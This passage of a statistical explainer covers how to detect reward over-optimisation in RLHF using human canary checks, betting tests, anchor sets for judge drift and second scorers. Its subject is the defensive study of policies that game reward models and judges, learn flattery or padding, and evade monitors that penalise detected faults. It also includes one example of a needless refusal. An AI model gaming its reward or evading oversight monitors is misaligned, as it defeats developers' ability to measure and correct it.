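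The measure is also expensive. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 graded answers to estimate it cleanly, whereas each check in the invented run uses 400 comparisons, and a person would have to score several answers to every prompt. Developers with a limited budget would do better to spend it on fresh comparisons with the reference. If they can afford to measure advantage correlation, the best time is before training or after replacing the reward model, when they have to choose between several candidates.

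*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings, collected before any optimisation, to predict how much people will gain from optimising a fixed reward. The predictions apply to small KL divergences. In the invented run, they would cover the second check, where the reward still largely matched the human ratings, but probably not the fourth.

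## Setting the alarm and deciding what to do when it sounds

Each check gives a human win rate and a reward-human gap, and both vary by chance even when the policy has not changed. Before the run, developers need to decide how large a change will trigger the alarm, and they need to collect enough ratings to detect a change of that size.

### How many comparisons a check needs

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent comparisons has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

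$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many ratings. Published win-rate curves often use fewer than 400. *AutoRule* (2025), which proposes a rule-based reward, tracked checkpoints' win rates on 128 examples, so each win rate near 50% was uncertain by about 9 points either way. It reports that win rates fell in two baseline runs after step 52, which is believable mainly because the decline continued over later checkpoints.

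Comparing two checkpoints is harder because both win rates are noisy. The number of comparisons needed at each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% false alarm rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 65% to 60%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.4675 / 0.0025$, or about 1,470 comparisons at each checkpoint. With only 400 at each, developers would detect this fall 31% of the time. The fall would have to be about 10 points for them to detect it 80% of the time.

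That calculation assumes a new random sample of prompts at each checkpoint. A canary set reuses the same prompts, so developers can compare results prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any two models tested on the same questions. The variance of the difference between scores $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

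The last term reduces the noise whenever both checkpoints tend to do well on the same prompts. In this invented case, people compare the policy with the reference answers on 735 prompts at two checkpoints:

| | Policy wins at the later check | Policy loses at the later check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wins at the earlier check | 373 | 105 |
| Policy loses at the earlier check | 68 | 189 |

The win rate has fallen from 65% to 60%, a net loss of 37 prompts. If developers ignore which prompts changed, the fall is 2.0 standard errors, which is barely significant. But the 562 prompts with the same result both times don't contribute to the difference. If the policy were no worse, the other 173 results should split about evenly between better and worse. Instead, 105 got worse and 68 got better, which is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. That margin gives 80% power, so pairing has halved the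 number of prompts required.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing gave a saving of about half across more than 100,000 pairs of models. But those tests all had right and wrong answers, and such tests include many questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Human preferences are probably less clear-cut. If the policy's chance of winning were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, and each prompt's chance were nearly the same at both checkpoints, pairing would save only a third and the requirement would be about 980. If every prompt had the same chance, pairing would save nothing. Developers can estimate the actual saving by having people rate two sets of answers from the starting model.

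When the set has too few prompts, the policy can answer each one several times. This reduces the noise from sampling answers and from individual raters' verdicts, but not the noise from training affecting answers to some prompts differently from others. New prompts are therefore at least as useful as extra answers to old ones, as in the search for rare hacks. Using simulated ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that more items helped more than more ratings per item when models were scored by counting wins, although the reverse held for two measures of average error.

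Several answers to one prompt are also not independent evidence, so developers should average them before calculating a standard error. Treating related results as independent can make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated this way. He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier answers. In one of his examples, this tripled the smallest variance achievable by resampling, because the model went from answering some questions correctly some of the time to getting each one always right or always wrong.

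Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when he averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. Having humans rate five checkpoints would cost five times as much as rating one. Dividing one check's prompts among a few neighbouring checkpoints evens out the random variation between checkpoints at no extra cost, but doesn't reduce the noise from answers and raters.

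### Which change to test

In the invented run in the previous section, the gap between the predicted and human win rates gave a clearer warning than the human win rate alone. At the third check, the human win rate had dropped two points, which is only 0.6 standard errors with 400 ratings per check and no pairing. If the reward model's prediction of 75% were right, the observed rate would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 15-point gap is almost 7 standard errors.

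Part of that estimate overstates the alarm's sensitivity. Developers should subtract the gap measured at the first check, but doing so adds that check's noise and reduces the result to about 4.3 standard errors. If the reward model overstates every lead by half, as in the earlier case of miscalibration, the gap is about 3 standard errors from zero. The gap is still much clearer than the fall in the win rate. Because every later check relies on the starting gap, the starting model's answers should get more ratings than those from any other checkpoint.

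With enough ratings, even a one-point gap will be statistically significant, though too small to matter in practice. Developers should therefore set a tolerance before the run and test whether the gap has grown beyond it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the third check would still raise an alarm, at about 2.9 standard errors above the tolerance. A second alarm can test whether the human win rate has fallen below that of an earlier checkpoint. Developers have reason to investigate when the gap alarm sounds, which will normally happen first, and to stop the run if a fall in the win rate is confirmed.

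Developers can also test the alarm before training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference found is a false positive, and running positive controls, whose effects are already known. For a canary set, developers would first compare two batches of answers from the starting model, and could use deliberately padded answers as the positive control. If the alarm sounds when the two batches are compared, its standard errors are probably too small. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

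### Twenty looks at the data

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If developers run 20 independent tests on a policy that never gets worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

When every check compares the policy with the same starting ratings, the checks share some of their noise, so the true figure is somewhat lower but still far above 5%.

Testing the ratings repeatedly as they accumulate also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) repeatedly simulated 200 tosses of a fair coin, testing for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests found bias in 16.5% of simulations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random, and tested for an effect after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests again gave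 far too many false positives. Repeated testing is common among people who know some statistics. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate among the planned tests. With 20 checks and an overall rate of 5%, each check is allowed a 0.25% false alarm rate. An alarm then requires a difference of 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting the fall from 65% to 60% takes about 2,800 unpaired comparisons per checkpoint, up from 1,470. With five checks it takes about 2,180, which is one reason to make fewer, larger checks. The shares can be unequal, so developers who expect trouble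 late in the run can reserve more of the 5% for later checks.

The correction can change conclusions considerably. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a reanalysis of a public comparison in which a third of the differences between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction. The correction also requires developers to fix the number of checks in advance. If the run goes on longer than planned, the planned checks will have used up the whole 5%, leaving none for the extra ones.

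### Tests that allow any number of looks

When ratings arrive steadily or the length of the run is unknown, the test must remain valid no matter how often anyone checks the results. Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that all is well, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

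Suppose the claim is that the policy beats the reference answers at least 60% of the time. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the policy wins comparison $i$ and 0 if it loses. After $n$ comparisons, the sceptic's wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_i\,(0.6-h_i)\right]$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda_i = 0.5$, every loss by the policy multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and every win multiplies it by 0.8. At a true win rate of exactly 60%, the average multiplier is $0.4\times1.3+0.6\times0.8=1$, so the sceptic gains nothing on average.

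Ville's inequality turns this into an alarm. If the claim is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Developers who want a false alarm rate of 5% can therefore check the wealth after every rating and stop when it reaches 20. If the policy's true win rate has fallen to 47%, reaching 20 typically takes about 90 ratings. If it is 57%, reaching 20 takes roughly 1,600 ratings even with the best choice of bet, because small differences are hard to detect with any test.

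The wealth carries over from one checkpoint to the next, so weak evidence from several checks can add up, but so can losses. If the sceptic keeps $\lambda = 0.5$ through 400 ratings of a healthy policy that wins 65% of the time, the wealth shrinks to less than a billionth of what it was. If the win rate then fell to 47%, it would take about 700 ratings to set off the alarm. The sceptic can avoid this by choosing each bet from the ratings so far, and betting little or nothing while the policy is doing well. This does not affect the guarantee, provided that each bet is fixed before its rating arrives.

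The guarantee also depends on how developers choose the prompts. If they work through the list in the same order at every checkpoint, earlier results partly reveal the next one, and the odds are no longer fair. Developers can avoid this by drawing each prompt at random from the whole set, with repeats allowed.

A test that stays valid at every look may have less power. In the coin simulation in *Bayes with No Shame*, the betting test raised a false alarm 3.1% of the time, below the 5% allowed, which suggests its threshold was stricter than necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a threshold set from calibration data instead, which can detect more but gives a weaker guarantee because an unlucky calibration sample can make it too lenient. For a handful of planned checks with hundreds of ratings each, a corrected threshold is simpler and probably at least as sensitive.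 The betting test is more useful when people rate a few answers every day or nobody knows how long the run will last.

### A changed judge or a worse system

Scores can fall because the answers got worse or because the scorer changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses betting tests to tell these causes apart in deployed language model services whose answers a second model, the judge, scores continuously. If the developers rent the judge, an unannounced update could make it stricter and lower the scores.

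Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-rated answers much like the stored half of a canary set. At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. Because the anchors don't change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Suppose the judge gives anchor $a$ a score $y(a)$ between 0 and 1, and its human rating on the same scale is $h(a)$. The difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so Li rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

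$$g = \frac{y(a)-h(a)+1}{2}$$

A judge that matches the human rating exactly gets 0.5. The baseline $q_0$ is the original judge's average $g$ over all the anchors. It need not be 0.5, because a judge that has always rated slightly higher than the humans has not drifted.

Two betting tests run on each rubric, a separate quality such as helpfulness or accuracy that the judge scores. One bets that the judge has become more lenient and the other that it has become harsher. For the lenient direction, the wealth after $n$ re-scorings is

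$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_i\,(g_i-q_0)\right]$$

and for the harsh direction the sign inside the brackets is reversed. The largest bet in the lenient direction is $\lambda = 1/q_0$, since anything larger could make the wealth negative. With $R$ rubrics there are $2R$ tests, so Li applies a Bonferroni correction and sounds the alarm when any of them reaches

$$\frac{2R}{\alpha}$$

In an invented example with one rubric and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 40. The baseline is 0.5, so the largest bet is 2. Suppose an update makes the judge exactly 0.1 more lenient on every answer, with no noise. The rescaling halves differences, so $g$ rises by 0.05 to 0.55. Each re-scoring then multiplies the wealth by $1+2\times0.05 = 1.1$. The wealth is 37.4 after 38 re-scorings and 41.1 after 39, which sets off the alarm.

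The largest bet would be too risky because real judges are noisy. If the judge gave the lowest possible score to just one anchor that people had given the highest, $g$ would be 0 and the sceptic would lose everything, with no way to recover. Li's procedure makes smaller bets, using the average and spread of the earlier gaps to set their size.

A separate betting test monitors the judge's scores for new answers and raises a system alarm when they fall. If the judge has become harsher, this alarm may sound before the anchor alarm does. Li therefore adds a guard window of $W$ items. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within $W$ items after the system alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the system alarm sounds and the anchor alarm hasn't sounded by the end of the window, the verdict is that the system got worse. A longer window reduces the chance of mistaking a change in the judge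 for a decline in the system, but it delays the verdict when the decline is real.

### How well the anchors worked

Li tested this on two sets of human-rated text, the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2 and the TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts from Stiennon and colleagues' work. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change happened at item 300. In the main set-up, Li used 200 anchors, had the judge re-score one after every fifth item, and allowed each of the two alarms a 10% false alarm rate.

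The streams included two real changes to the judge. In one, a slightly more lenient Gemini model silently replaced the original. In the other, the original model received stricter scoring instructions. Li tested the stricter instructions in 60 streams where only the judge changed and 60 where the system also got worse, and counted "judge" as the right verdict in both sets.

| Outcome | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
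|---|---|---|
| More lenient model, correctly blamed on the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions, correctly blamed on the judge (guard window of 50) | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions, correctly blamed on the judge (guard window of 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, betting test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

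The rolling z-test in the last row compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level and repeats the test with every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. Because it doesn't correct for this repetition, it raised false alarms on three-quarters of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams. When the judge did change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. A classical change detector called Page–Hinkley, with its threshold calibrated on unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected the more lenient model in only 8% of runs.

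The result of 60 out of 60 is a weaker test of assigning blame than it looks, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them, so there was little danger of blaming the system. The 60 also seem to include two alarms that sounded before the change, since another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%. The stricter instructions are a fairer test, but 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 came from streams where the system had also got worse, and that problem went unreported. Li reasons that once the judge has changed, any evidence from it that the system has got worse needs checking again from the beginning.

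There also have to be enough anchors, and they have to be re-scored often enough. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every twentieth item, and a guard window of 50, an artificial change in the judge was wrongly attributed to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. In the main set-up, the more lenient model took a median of about 500 items, or roughly 100 re-scorings, to detect on HelpSteer2, for shifts of no more than 0.072 on any rubric.

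Li's method monitors deployed systems, and these experiments did not test it during reinforcement learning. It would suit a run in which the second scorer is a rented model or developers retrain the reward model. Developers who host the scorer themselves can keep the same version throughout the run.

A deployed product is usually supposed to stay as good as it was, but a policy in training is supposed to change, so the healthy level used by the system alarm would have to rise as the policy improves. More importantly, the anchors, like all stored answers, can't reveal that the policy has learned to fool an unchanged judge. The system alarm wouldn't sound either, because the judge's scores for new answers would go up.

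### Confirming an alarm and reading the answers

When the alarm sounds, chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. Developers should sample new answers from the suspect checkpoint and from a good earlier one, mix in some stored answers from the starting model, and give the whole batch to people who did not rate the batch that triggered the alarm. Both checkpoints belong in the same batch because groups of raters differ. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that giving different batches to separate groups of raters adds variation, which takes more ratings to overcome.

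Confirming alarms with a second batch of ratings also reduces the false alarms caused by repeated checks. Suppose the first alarm and its confirmation each have a 5% false alarm rate and use independent ratings. A healthy checkpoint then has a 0.25% chance of triggering both, the same as under the Bonferroni correction for 20 checks. Developers need a second batch only after an alarm, which happens about once in 20 checks on a healthy run. However, requiring confirmation increases the chance of missing a real problem. If each stage has 80% power, the two together confirm only 64% of real falls.

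The fall that set off the alarm is probably an overestimate, because bad luck makes an alarm more likely. The second batch, used for confirmation, should therefore be large enough to detect the smallest fall that would matter. Developers should also decide beforehand to run only one confirmation, because ordering new batches until the alarm goes away is a form of peeking that makes them more likely to dismiss a real fall.

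Developers can continue training while they investigate an alarm if they have saved the earlier checkpoints and accept that some computing time may be wasted. Stopping immediately is safer when other people are already using the current policy.

The next step is to read the answers. The most revealing are those that the reward model was confident would win and that people rejected. Reading a few dozen of these confident errors beside earlier answers to the same prompts should show whether they have something in common, such as padding, a stock refusal or a faulty ending. The pattern of results also narrows down the cause:

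| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers lose more often; raters judge stored answers as before | The policy has got worse | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Fresh and stored answers both get lower ratings than before | The raters' standards have shifted | Retrain the raters and repeat the check |
| The gap grows but the human win rate holds steady | The reward no longer measures progress, or was miscalibrated | Check the calibration; plan to replace the reward model |
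| A frozen reward model gives stored answers new scores | A software fault | Fix it and recalculate the predictions |
| The averages look normal but raters comment on a few bizarre answers | A rare exploit, possibly spreading | Write targeted prompts and check again soon |

### Going back and repairing the reward

If the decline is real, developers should return to an earlier checkpoint, normally the one with the highest human win rate. Several checkpoints will often have win rates too close to separate, like the second and third in the invented run. The second is the better choice there, mainly because its reward-human gap was much smaller. Choosing checkpoints with the canary set also makes later results on that set look slightly too good. The amount of training lost depends on how far apart the checks are and how large a fall the stopping rule, such as Ye and Benton's, allows.

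Resuming from the earlier checkpoint would risk the same problem, because the reward still favours whatever the policy learned to exploit. The proper fix is to collect new human comparisons on the policy's recent answers and retrain the reward model. These comparisons should use training prompts, not canary prompts, so that the canary set can still test the new reward model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to retrain a reward model over several rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy on it with PPO. Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, although some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the improvement in the true reward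 levelled off after three rounds.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. A reward model that has seen only the newest answers may fail to recognise old faults if the policy returns to them. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, though it left less room for improvement. Policies trained onward from later rounds often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

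These experiments used a policy of only 410 million parameters and retrained on a schedule rather than in response to an alarm. Still, they suggest that rolling back to a checkpoint from just before the alarm may not be enough, because that checkpoint may already have started learning to hack the reward. If the first repair fails, it is sensible to try again from the starting model.

Strengthening the KL penalty requires no new labels, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. If Gao and colleagues are right that the penalty acts like early stopping, a stronger one may produce a policy no better than the earlier checkpoint. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with a KL penalty. The paper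 attributes this to the penalty restricting what the policy could learn. The comparison covered one model and used no human raters, so it is weak evidence, but a stronger penalty still seems best as a temporary measure while people label new answers.

### Keeping the alarm out of the reward

Automating the response to an alarm by subtracting from the reward whenever the check finds a problem would destroy the check. A canary set is informative because nothing in training pushes the policy to do well on it. Once the alarm affects the reward, training favours any answer that doesn't set it off, including bad answers the check misses. A quiet alarm could then mean either that the problem has gone or that the policy has learned to avoid detection, and developers would have no independent measurement to distinguish the two.

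Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work, and that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors when training penalises what the monitors detect. Their monitors were automatic, but a model trained to imitate the canary raters could be evaded in the same way.

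Developers can still penalise a fault that the alarm reveals. If the policy has started padding its answers, they can collect new comparisons between short and padded answers to training prompts and train the reward model to prefer the short ones. They should not use the canary raters' verdicts for this, so that the next check can show whether the policy has stopped padding.

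## Replacing most human ratings with a second scorer

The alarms in the previous section require people to rate fresh answers at every check, so 20 checks of 400 answers take 8,000 ratings. A second scorer, which plays no part in the training reward, can rate the same answers far faster and at much lower cost. It may be another reward model or a language model prompted to judge answers.

Developers first calibrate the second scorer on the stored pairs, as they do with the reward model, so that its scores predict how often people will prefer an answer. This calibration can become inaccurate once the policy writes answers unlike the stored ones, so people still rate a random sample of new answers at each check.

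### Correcting the scorer with a sample

The sample measures how far the scorer is from human opinion at that checkpoint, and developers use the difference to correct the scorer's average over all the answers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation. Suppose the scorer rates $N$ fresh answers and people rate a random $n$ of them, the sample $S$. Let $f_i$ be the scorer's probability that the policy's answer beats the reference, and let $h_i$ be 1 if a person prefers the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. The estimated human win rate is

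$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(h_j - f_j)$$

In an invented example, a canary set has 2,000 prompts and people rate the answers to 400 of them. The scorer's average is 66% over all 2,000 answers and 67% over the 400 in the sample. People give the policy a win rate of 61% on the same 400. The scorer therefore overestimates the win rate by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 66% − 6 = 60%. This is one point below the 61% from human ratings alone because the scorer's average was one point higher on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample slightly favoured the policy by chance.

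The standard error has two parts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2}{N}+\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_{h-f}^2}$$

The first part is the noise that would remain if people rated all $N$ answers, and the second is the noise added by having them rate only $n$. For a win rate of 60%, $\sigma_h^2$ is 0.24. If the human-minus-scorer differences have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 human ratings alone. Adding the scorer makes 400 human ratings about as informative as 500 without it.

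The estimate stays correct on average even if the scorer is badly biased, as long as the sample is random. But a poor scorer can make the estimate noisier. Suppose a judge labels each answer only as a win or a loss, and its labels differ from people's on 30% of answers, equally often in each direction. The differences between the human and judge ratings then have a variance of 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the human ratings alone, so developers would do better to ignore the judge. Converting its labels into calibrated probabilities reduces the variance to about 0.21, slightly better than using no judge.

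### How many ratings a scorer can save

Even a perfect scorer would leave much of the noise, because it cannot predict which rater will see which answer. If a share $q$ of people prefer the policy's answer to some prompt, the best possible prediction is $q$, and a single rating still varies around it with variance $q(1-q)$. Two people agree about that answer with probability $1-2q(1-q)$. The average leftover variance is therefore $(1-A)/2$, where $A$ is the overall rate at which people agree with one another. Human ratings on their own have a variance of at most ¼, so the largest share of ratings that any scorer can save, for the same precision, is

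$$1-\frac{(1-A)/2}{1/4} = 2A-1$$

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 66.9% of news-summary comparisons. At that rate, a perfect scorer with unlimited fresh answers to rate would save only about a third of the human ratings. To save half, people would have to agree at least 75% of the time. Replacing nearly all of the ratings is realistic for factual checks, where agreement can be close to 100%, but not for general preferences. (This calculation assumes one rating per answer and no ties.)

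Developers who use far fewer human ratings than this therefore either accept a wider margin of error or reuse the correction from an earlier check. Reusing a correction requires no new human ratings, but it assumes that the scorer's bias has stayed constant, and the bias is most likely to change when the policy is learning to exploit something. As a hypothetical example, if the scorer was 1 point too generous at the second check and is 15 points too generous at the fourth, reusing the second check's correction would overstate the win rate by 14 points.

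The correction is also worth plotting. In the example above it is −6 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the second scorer's ratings are clearly too high. If the correction was close to zero earlier in the run, either the policy has started producing answers that the second scorer also overrates or the scorer has changed. Li's anchor set can detect a change in the scorer.

Between human checks, the second scorer can rate every saved checkpoint and show when to bring the next check forward. For this use, it must make different mistakes from the training reward, but its ratings don't have to match human ratings exactly.

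### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

Bai and colleagues tested a second scorer by randomly splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies on the scores of one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, to score the same policies throughout training. No people rated the answers in this experiment.

The researchers did this for seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all seven policies learned from a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each learned from a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gave 49 curves for each set of runs.

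In every case, the two scores agreed closely at first and later separated, with the test model giving the lower score. In the run described in most detail, they stayed together for about 150,000 training samples, and then the train model's average rose further and further above the test model's. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest test model. Some of the small runs became unstable and ended early, probably because nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so answers from much smaller models were unlike most of the reward models' training data.

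This is good evidence that a policy learns to exploit quirks of the particular reward model it trains on. It doesn't show when people would have noticed a problem. Bai and colleagues warn that the two reward models may fail in the same places. The design makes this likely, because the random split trains both models on choices by the same crowdworkers about answers from the same language models. If the crowdworkers overrated long answers, both models would learn to do the same.

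When two scorers share an error, the gap between their scores can understate the gap between reward and true quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that the second scorer shares, and an error unique to the reward model. Let all three be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers). When selection for high scores raises the training reward by 2 points, true quality rises by 1 point and each error by 0.5. The second scorer's score includes true quality and the shared error, so it rises by 1.5 points. The gap between the scorers is then 0.5 points, while the gap between reward and quality is 1 point. If the scorers shared all their errors, there would be no gap between their scores.

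### How often scorers fail together

One remedy is to take the second scorer from a different source. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this at the end of training in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. They studied policies that users can steer between goals with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", all built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first compared several training methods using the reward models from training, then rescored the same answers with reward models that had not been used in training.

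Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead under the new scorers. An older method called Rewards-in-Context collapsed, although it had done well under the original ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the original reward models instead of the goals behind them. That is plausible, since Rewards-in-Context puts target scores from those models into its training prompts. It also learns by imitation, so a policy can apparently overfit to a scorer even without reinforcement learning. No people rated the answers in this comparison, and a gap between scorers doesn't by itself show which one is closer to human opinion.

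An example in the same paper illustrates a fault that new scorers might miss. With the two goals weighted equally, the MAESTRO policy answers a question about which animals one can hunt for fun by listing deer, ducks and other game and advising the user to check local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Lee and colleagues present this change as successful steering, and the refusal probably does score well on harmlessness. A second harmlessness scorer trained on similar judgments could easily reward it too, though most people would presumably find it useless.

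Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, give a rough idea of how often this happens. They collected human labels for 1,200 pairs of answers from language models trained to please an automatic judge, either GPT-4 or a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three people labelled each pair, with high agreement (Fleiss's kappa of at least 0.78). One of the baselines flagged answers on which different judges disagreed. It found 66% of the cases that people had marked as gaming the judge, and 67% of its flags were right. It probably missed some of the rest because the judges made the same mistake. Disagreement among several reward models worked slightly better.

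Disagreement can also be noise. In *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026), a Claude model and a GPT model scored answers from small policies, about the size of GPT-2, at successive checkpoints. Each judge was given a one-line instruction to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10. The most aggressive training run provided 256 comparisons between one checkpoint's answer to a prompt and the next checkpoint's answer. In 9.4% of them, one judge's score rose while the other's fell. Abahana calls this "evaluator gaming", but two noisy judges' scores would sometimes move in opposite directions even if the answers had not really changed.

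The same problem affects Abahana's measure of reward hacking, which counts every case where the training reward rises and the Claude judge's score falls. In the aggressive run, both scores moved in 120 of the 256 comparisons. Both rose 26 times and both fell 27 times. The reward rose while the judge's score fell 37 times, and the reverse happened 30 times. If the two scores moved independently at random, each combination would occur about 30 times, and a count of 37 could easily arise by chance. The study has no human labels to check whether those 37 cases were reward hacking.

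Averages can hide changes on individual prompts. Abahana found that in 3 of the 12 training settings, the average reward never rose while the average judge score fell from one checkpoint to the next, even though this happened on some prompts. For a canary set, it makes sense to have people read the answers to prompts where the two scores repeatedly diverge.

### Changing the format of an answer

Several proposed checks try to do without new human ratings altogether. The Evaluator Stress Test that Akter and colleagues propose looks for answers whose high scores depend on presentation. For each answer, a program makes five versions with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and five with different wording. The judge scores all of them. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ is the average fall in score when the format changes and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$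 the average fall when the wording changes, the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value above 0.6 counts as a warning. For a good summary in the paper, the two falls were 0.08 and 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35. For a repetitive one full of bullet points and headings, they were 0.31 and −0.12, meaning that the reworded versions scored higher than the original. Here $G$ comes to about 1.6, even though Akter and colleagues describe it as lying between 0 and 1.

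The second quantity, $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$, is also a doubtful measure of content. The reworded versions must pass automatic checks that they keep the original meaning, so a judge that scored only content should give them the same score. $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ would then be near zero, and even a trivial effect of format would push $G$ above the threshold.

Still, the test did find many cases where answers exploited format. The researchers combined it with two other detectors, one of which tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores. The other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. They also built three sets of 150 exploits that don't depend on format, and had three people verify them. The table gives the share of exploits that each approach found:

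| Kind of exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation with human scores | All detectors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident invention | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Flattering agreement | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Made-up citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

The stress test misses nearly nine in ten flattering answers because they remain flattering in any format. The detector that finds most of them compares the judge's ratings with people's, much as a canary set does.

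Akter and colleagues report that the detector warned of a decline a median of three checkpoints before people noticed it, and this early warning also seems to depend on human scores. In their summarisation runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector warned at the fourth. With the Llama judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58 and the warning came at the third. Measuring this correlation on new answers requires new human scores, although the researchers say that monitoring needs no further human labels after an initial calibration.

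Other details make the three-checkpoint figure hard to rely on. The published procedure allows no warnings during the first five checkpoints, which are reserved for calibration, and this conflicts with warnings at the third and fourth. The 1,200 labelled pairs cover 32 training conditions with ten checkpoints each. If the pairs are spread evenly, each checkpoint has fewer than four, far too few to track a correlation unless the researchers pooled conditions or had more ratings.

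The comparison is also generous, because it counts a decline as noticeable only when the human win rate falls below 50%. In the invented run from earlier sections, the reward-human gap set off the alarm at the third check, and the win rate did not fall below 50% until the fourth. By this definition, ordinary human checks would also have warned of the decline in advance.

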